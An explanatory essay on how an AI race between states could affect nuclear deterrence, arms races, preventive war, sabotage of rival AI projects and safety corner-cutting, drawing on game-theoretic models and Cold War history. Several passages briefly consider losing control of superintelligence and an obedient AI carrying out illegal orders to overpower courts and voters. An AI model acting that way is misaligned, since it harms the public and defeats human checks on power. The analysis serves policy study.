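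An attacker would have to find and sink all of a state's submarines at about the same time, before any could fire. The defender could respond with decoys, or even keep submarines in a large lake, where enemy ships could not follow. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States could use Lake Superior, Russia could use Lake Baikal and China could use Qinghai Lake.

Missile launchers on trucks are easier to see but can move. AI could combine satellite images, radio signals and past movements to predict where they might go next. In the survey, 87 percent of practitioners thought AI could infer sensitive information from public data. A commander can defeat prediction by choosing the route at random and keeping it secret. Satellites could still see a truck on the road, so its owner would also need decoys and cover. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining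 data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

The attacker's greatest difficulty is that it must destroy so many targets at once. Suppose the rival has 200 single-warhead missiles on separate launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, it has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.995 percent per launcher. It could never test the whole plan, so it could not know whether it had reached that rate.

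Missile defence improves those odds. If a shield stopped nine out of ten of the missiles that survived, the chance that none got through would rise from 13 to 82 percent. An 18 percent chance of losing at least one city would still deter most governments, but it might not deter one that expected to be attacked anyway. The launchers' chances of surviving may also not be independent, since one flaw in software they all shared could disable many at once.

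Such a shield might become affordable. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a state leading in AI could automate much of its defence industry's expensive design and production work while its rival's costs stayed the same. If an interceptor then cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense by Nitze's cost test for missile defence.

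But the comparison assumes roughly one interceptor per missile. If a defender needs 1,000 orbital interceptors for each missile its rival adds, as in the earlier example, it would spend $100 million to offset $1 million of the rival's spending. Ground-based interceptors avoid that problem, but cheap decoys can still exhaust them.

A rival could also avoid relying on missiles that follow a predictable path. Russia's answers to American missile defence include Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon adds that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. To protect against cyberattacks, it could isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and send orders using printed codes. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the country's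 lesser problems.

His case against a confident first strike is persuasive, but the countermeasures would take time. A leading state that used AI to speed up its own preparations might finish before the countermeasures were in place, at least against a small or outdated arsenal. Some would also make the world more dangerous, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident or fall into someone else's hands. In the practitioner survey, nuclear specialists most feared an accidental war, perhaps after AI gave a false warning of an attack.

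### Getting around nuclear weapons

A state that leads in AI might not need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons to benefit from its lead. It is hard to make a threat of nuclear war believable over a disputed island or a disabled power station, so AI could help the state win smaller disputes. By Fearon's reasoning, the outcome would depend partly on which side cared more about what was at stake.

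States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector would be in much greater danger. AI could plausibly give a great power decisive superiority over them long before it could do so over China or the United States. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and how much American forces helped defend it would depend on the risks Washington was willing to take.

Even then, victory would not guarantee the leader the political result it wanted. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that "wonder weapons" would leave in place many of the limits on turning military power into political results, such as those the United States met in Afghanistan.

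### Three views of what AI changes

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security experts and identified three ways AI could change relations between states. It could affect states' ability to use or deter force, the resources that make them powerful, and their understanding of one another. The researchers do not predict that one state will gain a decisive advantage. They think much depends on whether AI's abilities improve gradually with more computing power or jump suddenly.

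Military planning is their example of a jump. A move may look good for the next five steps and turn out to be a trap at the sixth. A side whose AI can plan only five steps ahead will walk into a trap set by a rival that can plan six. One more step of foresight can therefore matter far more than the previous one did.

The OpenAI paper also asks whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. No one knows, so the paper suggests measuring how much useful AI output each country can sustain and how quickly its government could take over computing power in an emergency. The American advantage could be smaller by the second measure, because private companies own most of the chips. OpenAI has an interest in persuading governments that computing power is a national resource, but the paper warns that a country could weaken itself by investing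 too much in the wrong kind of AI.

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, examines how AGI could cause either Washington or Beijing to gain or lose power and influence. Stokes takes seriously the possibility that China could overcome the American lead with a surprise breakthrough, and points to its progress in robotics. Robots could be very important to gaining a decisive advantage because they might shorten the time between designing a weapon and producing it. A country with slightly worse models but much better factories could then be the one to turn AI into military power.

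The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, published Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen's *AI and Grand Strategy* in 2026. The paper argues that a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten the American homeland. Lonergan and Jensen expect several centers of AI power to emerge, and think nuclear deterrence will keep the United States secure. They say the government should invest in computing, energy and supply chains at home, trade for what the country cannot make, and avoid military commitments abroad. They hope machines could replace some soldiers and reduce the defence budget.

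This strategy follows naturally if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. Its weak point is Taiwan, which makes many of the advanced chips that CSIS says the United States cannot easily produce at home. China could threaten those factories without threatening American territory. A government that followed the strategy would first have to build up other sources of chips, or accept that it might have to defend Taiwan.

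### A race that defeats itself

Unlike Fearon, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these assumptions make racing irrational.

If superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project developing it before it was finished. If the rival could steal the results instead, the leading state would lose its advantage. To stay ahead of everyone, that state would also need its AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn to control it.

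A successful project would create a further danger at home, because whoever controlled an AI able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower courts, voters and the country's own soldiers. An obedient AI might carry out an illegal order that an officer could refuse. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, especially if a small group had built the system quickly and in secret.

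They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, the kind of game that Jervis called the Stag Hunt, and not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their example gives these payoffs to a state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The state does better by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. By this reasoning, inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

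The best reply is that these numbers understate the harm of being left behind. By the paper's own assumptions, a state that holds back while its rival races ends up at the rival's mercy. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, restraint is better only when p is above about 86 percent. The game is still a trust dilemma, but it requires much more trust. If a government thought that winning alone was worth 12, more than mutual restraint, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the government would race whatever its rival did.

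Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why this reasoning is persuasive. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. They reasonably reply that war and the loss of democracy would add to the risks of building. But those dangers would restrain a government only if it believed in them.

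Checking that a rival has stopped may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. But companies now develop their most advanced models as commercial products, on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier research Katzke and Futerman rely on, argue in the RAND collection that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike and so closely connected.

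*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concedes that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but considers that certainty implausible and argues that each state can influence the other's choice. Governments could also make it less dangerous to come second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy. If a state were confident that its deterrent would survive a rival's superintelligence, its payoff from being left behind would be far better than −50. It would then need less trust to hold back, and would have less reason to race.

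## Do such races end in war?

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race for superintelligence could provoke an attack before the race is over. Many people think arms races lead to war, while others think strong militaries on both sides keep the peace. Political scientists have tested these beliefs against nearly two centuries of disputes. Disputes between countries in an arms race end in war more often than other disputes, but the difference is much smaller than the first study suggested, and it's hard to show that the races cause the wars.

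### Counting disputes and wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending to find how fast it was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two states' growth rates and counted a high result as an arms race. By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

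Critics found two main problems with Wallace's method. He multiplied the two states' rates of spending growth, so increases of 25 percent and 4 percent gave the same score, 100, as increases of 10 percent each. One state's build-up could therefore pass for a race. He also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single crisis in 1914 became several wars in his data. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, which began fighting in the last weeks of a war already under way.

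Diehl (1983) recoded the major-power disputes of 1816 to 1970. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of the 73 without one. The difference could easily be chance, since 13 disputes at the second rate would have produced one or two wars instead of three. Diehl's result undermines the enormous effect Wallace reported, but 13 arms races are too few to rule out a smaller one.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The link to war was positive and statistically significant in every test, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows one of these tests, except for its last row, which is a provisional count from a newer set of confrontations between rival states of all sizes.

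| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| **Newer count** | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In Sample's test, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars as those that did not. But about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no race before them.

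All these studies start with a dispute, so they would miss any arms race that frightened two states into avoiding disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races first, among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, and then looked at what followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars. This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that arms races keep the peace.

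### States that arm because they expect war

Even a reliable link between arms races and war would not prove that the races cause wars, because governments arm when they think a war is coming. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes are bitter and 800 are mild, and that 25 percent of the bitter ones and 5 percent of the mild ones end in war, whether or not the states arm. If states arm in 80 percent of the bitter disputes and 10 percent of the mild ones, about 18 percent of the disputes in which they arm will end in war, compared with 6 percent of the others, even though arming has no effect.

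Then 240 disputes would involve an arms race, and 44 of them, or 18 percent, would become wars. Of the 760 disputes without an arms race, 46, or 6 percent, would become wars. The ratio of these rates is three to one, about the same as Sample's, even though arming has no effect on war in this example.

Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this with a model that treats getting into a dispute and going to war as separate steps, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But such a model can correct only for hostility that researchers have measured. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl had asked researchers to stop repeating the same test and find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl studied arms races within longer rivalries and found that they made war more likely mainly when the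 rivalry was already old. In work on Greece and Turkey, Ioannis Nioutsikos attributes the lack of progress since then to the difficulty of identifying motives, since two neighbours can build up their forces at the same time for unrelated reasons.

These statistics are an even weaker guide to races for a new technology, because they mostly measure military spending. The Assault Breaker missile project alarmed the Soviet General Staff but would have made little difference to the American defence budget, and that budget excludes the private money behind most American AI. Many of the disputes also predate nuclear weapons. Sample's 26 percent is therefore not a sound estimate of the chance that the AI race will end in a war between the United States and China.

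### Britain and Germany at sea

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the usual example of an arms race that ended in war. In 1898 Germany passed a law to build 19 battleships, and in 1900 doubled the target to 38. Tirpitz did not expect to match the Royal Navy, but he wanted a fleet that could damage it badly enough to leave Britain exposed to other naval powers even after a victory. He thought this threat would make Britain treat Germany with more respect.

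Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought more of its warships home. In 1908 Germany began ordering four large modern warships a year. The following March the head of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 of them by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. Campaigners with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait" got the government to order eight ships in one year instead of four.

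The naval race between Britain and Germany was slowing before the First World War began. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912 to look for a deal. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which Britain thought would leave France at Germany's mercy, so the talks failed. But Germany was also worried about the French and Russian armies, and it could not afford to compete with them and the British navy at once. Its naval spending fell from more than half of its army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany had 17.

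The Anglo-German naval race was most intense in 1909, five years before war broke out, which suggests that mounting pressure from the race did not cause the war. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans, and Britain entered the war after Germany invaded Belgium. The naval race still affected which side Britain took. In 1912 Britain had agreed to concentrate its fleet in the North Sea while France concentrated in the Mediterranean. This left France's northern coast undefended, and on 2 August 1914 the British Cabinet promised to protect it. The race had also convinced many British officials that Germany was the main threat. It probably contributed more to widening the continental war than to starting it.

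The race on land is a more plausible cause of war. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways to bring it to the German border faster, and German generals expected it to be too strong to defeat by about 1917. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months because the navy wasn't ready. The historian Fritz Fischer later treated this meeting as evidence that Germany had planned the war, but others point out that few preparations followed.

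### The Washington treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began another naval race, but this time they stopped it by agreement. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping more than sixty large warships, built or planned, and named each one. The treaty of February 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years and capped their size at 35,000 tons.

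In negotiating the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan wanted 70 percent of American battleship strength, but American code-breakers had read its messages and knew that it would settle for 60. The Japanese navy could accept this partly because the treaty also banned new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Without a strong base nearby, an American fleet would have had to cross an ocean to fight Japan, so each navy was strongest close to home. Battleships were also large enough that each country could count the others'.

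The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. The London treaty of 1930 restricted cruisers too, but many Japanese officers thought its terms humiliating. These officers gained influence over the government after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired two years later. Japan then secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

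The treaty gave the three navies about fourteen years without a battleship race and saved them all money. It could not settle who would control China, which was the main quarrel between Japan and the United States. Such agreements may last only while each side tolerates the political situation they preserve.

### When a closing window tempts a state to strike

In 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. An American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 made waiting even worse for Japan, because its navy was using up its oil reserves. Japan attacked that December knowing that it would probably lose a long war but expecting its chances to be worse later.

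Moltke had reasoned similarly about Russia. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains why a bargain may not remove the temptation. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was strong. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A numerical example shows when striking now makes sense. Suppose a declining state values lasting peace at 100 and defeat at zero, and that fighting subtracts 30 whoever wins. It has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, so that war is worth 70 − 30 = 40. If it waits, its chance falls to 40 percent, and a war would be worth only 10. If q is the probability that its rival attacks later, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) + 10q, or 100 − 90q. Striking now is therefore better only if q is above two-thirds.

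So even on narrow military grounds, a shift in power justifies preventive war only if the state is also fairly sure that its rival will attack. If the loss from fighting is 200 instead of 30, as it might be in a nuclear war, the probability of that attack (q) has to be above 88 percent, and nuclear weapons also make a later attack less likely.

### Why the superpowers did not strike

Truman's government rejected preventive war when the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had fewer. Some American officers proposed it again under Eisenhower, who wondered about it before ruling it out in a policy paper at the end of 1954. By September 1961, American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. A White House adviser, Carl Kaysen, outlined a surprise attack that might destroy most of the Soviet nuclear weapons able to reach the United States. But a few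 surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and hundreds of shorter-range missiles threatened Europe. A few years later, the Soviet force was too large and too well protected for such an attack.

Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before China's first test, and decided against it. The preventive strikes that did take place hit countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran in 2025. After the 1981 raid, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret programme.

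The superpowers also kept their proxy wars from becoming a direct war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, credit this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, recognized each other's nuclear red lines, and had some distance from the forces they sponsored. Kempkey and her colleagues worry that AI will leave leaders less time in a crisis and make it harder for them to know what is true.

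### Would a state attack to stop AGI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. It concludes that the probability of such a war is low, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The second conclusion is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know how much it was worth and might be better able to win. In 1946, General Groves made a similar case for protecting the atomic monopoly.

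RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it identifies four things that matter: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its cost, and whether conflict looks inevitable. In the example above, these are the fall from 70 to 40 percent, the 70 percent chance of winning now, the cost of 30, and the value of q.

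Leaders' beliefs about AGI could affect whether they attack a rival. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would think a state that is behind has time to catch up. If they expect an enemy bent on destroying them to gain sudden and permanent dominance, they may gamble on war, or "roll the iron dice" in RAND's phrase. Warning leaders about the power of AGI could therefore make an attack more likely, even if the warning is correct. RAND suggests making attacks less useful by spreading computing across many protected data centres. A rival might see this as preparation to race without interruption, and would have more sites to inspect under any agreement.

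Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack. Leaders in both countries may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack may not stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power over computers that look harmless would be an extraordinary risk. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and it might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

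AI could also cause a war that neither side would choose if it were better informed. A rival's AI is harder to count than its missiles, so both governments might overestimate their chances of winning. One might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. But Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that faster progress towards AGI could steady relations between states. Rendall and colleagues describe the hope that AI will reduce misjudgements and help to monitor agreements.

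Katzke and Futerman list three ways a state might race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could still win. Rivals are already unlikely to miss the importance of superintelligence, given how openly Americans discuss it, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that the project could stay secret. Rivals would think they could still win only if the race were close, and in a close race the leader cannot count on winning either.

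### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could use the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly damage it, and then openly attack its power supply or computers. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, quotes their warning that some leaders might then consider physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought these would probably be unnecessary.

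AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the plan by arguing that no state could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. An American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for instance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the claim that states will sabotage each other's projects anyway from the claim that governments should make the threat stronger and more reliable. IAPS also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

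The Cold War comparison is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, without a clear sign of when that will be. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat is not credible, has no clear threshold and would make relations less stable. It proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and stronger defences instead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also examined the plan for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

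Sabotage might also gain too little time. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. If an attack destroyed an AI model, the company could restore it from copies kept elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how they had built it. If a rival is six months behind and each successful attack delays the leader by two months, the rival needs three to catch up, and the leader improves its security after each one.

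Hendrycks and his co-authors may still be right that states will try sabotage. A government that can't be sure of stopping its rival might think a delay of a few months worthwhile, especially if it could deny responsibility. The greater danger is that it would move on to bombing when quieter methods failed.

### Data centres as targets

The possibility of war over AI entered public debate in the late summer of 2026. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS recommended that officials rehearse scenarios in which Washington might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and suggested preparing to copy or steal the technology if China got it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, highlighted the most extreme option, an attack on Chinese data centres.

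愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports that Stokes discussed measures from diplomacy to bombing Chinese AI data centres, and acknowledged that bombing could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless because no one could be sure what the data centres were for. Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and even the American mainland. He said he wanted to deter a war.

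Neither man speaks for his government, but the exchange shows how a plan meant as a precaution can look like a threat. It also gave Hu a reason to call for more Chinese nuclear weapons. Data centres are already targets in smaller wars. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is a more likely place for a war to start, because China claims the island and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous because of the island's chip factories, though China's claim is much older than the chip industry. An invasion would probably not secure a supply of chips, since the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and fighting could easily wreck them.

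If China believed that the United States was about to win a decisive advantage in AI, it might gain more by stopping Taiwan's chip production than by taking it over. A blockade would cut off many of the chips that American companies need. American export controls mean that China would lose less from a blockade, because it can't buy the best chips anyway. Selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200 increases what it would lose.

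The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips by making more advanced ones at home. Once it succeeds, a blockade will do much less damage to American AI. Until then, a Chinese government that feared AGI enough might see the years of construction as its last chance to do serious damage with a blockade.

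## Do races make their participants less careful?

A race can do serious damage without starting a war if the people in it skip precautions to finish first. Formal models show why a sensible team might do this, and several Cold War accidents followed rushed work. But haste doesn't explain all of those accidents, and under some conditions a close race is safer than an uneven one.

### A race between two teams

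*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

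Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's strength, and the leader is ahead in capability by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

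s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can't be any safer than Δ/e without losing the race, so it settles at that level. (If Δ/e is more than 1, it can take every precaution and still win.)

For example, suppose Δ is 0.2, e is 0.4, and the leader starts at a safety level of 0.9. The follower gets about 0.7 by undercutting and 0.54 by holding back, so it undercuts. The leader then has to lower its safety to get back in front, and the two keep cutting until the leader reaches 0.5. At that point the follower would get 0.3 either way, so it stops, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e is 1, the leader has to go down to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can stay completely safe.

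A bigger lead also reduces the danger. Doubling Δ to 0.4 removes it when e is 0.4 and lowers it from 80 to 60 percent when e is 1. These percentages depend on the model's simple rules, in which the slightest lead guarantees victory and each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, so they are not estimates of the risk from real AI.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities vary at random over a range twice as wide as the safety scale.

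| Chance of disaster | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams can't tell who is ahead, because each corner a team cuts then improves its chance of winning only slightly. A team that knows how far behind it is can work out exactly how much safety to give up. Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to protect the success it would have if it won. But if the race depends mostly on capability and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough not to need to take risks.

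The result about information is surprising, since satellite photographs helped end American fears of a missile gap. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reconsidered the question with a model in which a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't always guarantee victory. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. The paper found that a race is usually less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Whether spying on a rival's AI makes a race safer therefore depends partly on how much a small lead improves a state's chances of winning.

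### When safety research backfires

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to use it safely. They show that making a risky technology safer can do less good than expected, or even increase the danger, because states become more willing to use it, an effect economists call risk compensation.

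For example, a state might value winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster at −100. It can deploy a weak or a strong version of a technology. The weak version has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins half the time, so it is worth 47 on average. The strong version wins 70 percent of the time if it causes no disaster. If its chance of disaster is 20 percent, it is worth only 36, and the state chooses the weak version. If safety researchers then cut the strong version's risk to 10 percent, its value rises to 53. The state switches to the strong version, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 percent to 10 percent.

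More safety research would eventually make the world safer than it was at the start, once it cut the strong version's risk below 2 percent. It would help immediately if the state was going to deploy the strong version anyway, as a state desperate to win might.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two companies that share the risk of a disaster. In their model, the companies race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high enough.

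Stafford and his colleagues also found that a race is sometimes more dangerous when the rivals are further apart. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing rival uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile rival may gamble on the technology while it is behind. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because that rival can compete without gambling.

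Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people racing in pairs. In each round a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

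The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this effect was weaker and did not appear in every version of the analysis. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions failed, someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

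### Accidents in earlier races

The clearest case of deadly haste was in the missile race. The Soviet Union was developing the R-16 missile in response to the American Atlas. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), the missile's engineers were ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, then decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, sent the first missile to the test range with many technical problems unsolved.

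On 24 October technicians were working on the fuelled missile on the launch pad when its second-stage engine fired. The explosion killed dozens of people, including Nedelin. A government commission led by Leonid Brezhnev blamed a flaw in the control system, but it also found that the managers had made some hasty decisions without considering the consequences. Rivalry with the United States explains why the Soviet Union wanted the missile soon, but the November deadline was set to coincide with a celebration. The R-16 first flew in February 1961, still five months ahead of the original target.

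Four people died in the space race in the first four months of 1967. Three of them, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died on 27 January when a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a ground test. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The review board could not identify the exact source of the fire, though it suspected an electrical fault. It criticized the wiring, the amount of flammable material and the lack of preparation for an emergency, but it did not name the schedule as the cause. Some of NASA's own staff did blame the schedule. The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his team that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule".

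On 24 April 1967 the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. None of the spacecraft's uncrewed test flights had fully succeeded, but Soviet officials wanted a spectacular mission after two years without a crewed flight. The official investigation found that the main parachute had stuck in its container. It did not blame political pressure, though the decision to put a person on board after such poor tests is hard to explain without that pressure. A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the launch is less reliable, because it rests mainly on the recollections of a former KGB officer.

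The Castle Bravo test shows that ignorance can be as dangerous as haste. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had expected about 6. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

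Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said publicly that the wind had not followed the forecast, but the organisers had gone ahead even though the forecast had become less favourable the night before. Going ahead was careless, and the United States was hurrying to build a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry. But no official inquiry established that the designers got the yield wrong because they were rushed. A slower programme might have studied lithium-7 more closely, or it might have made the same assumption.

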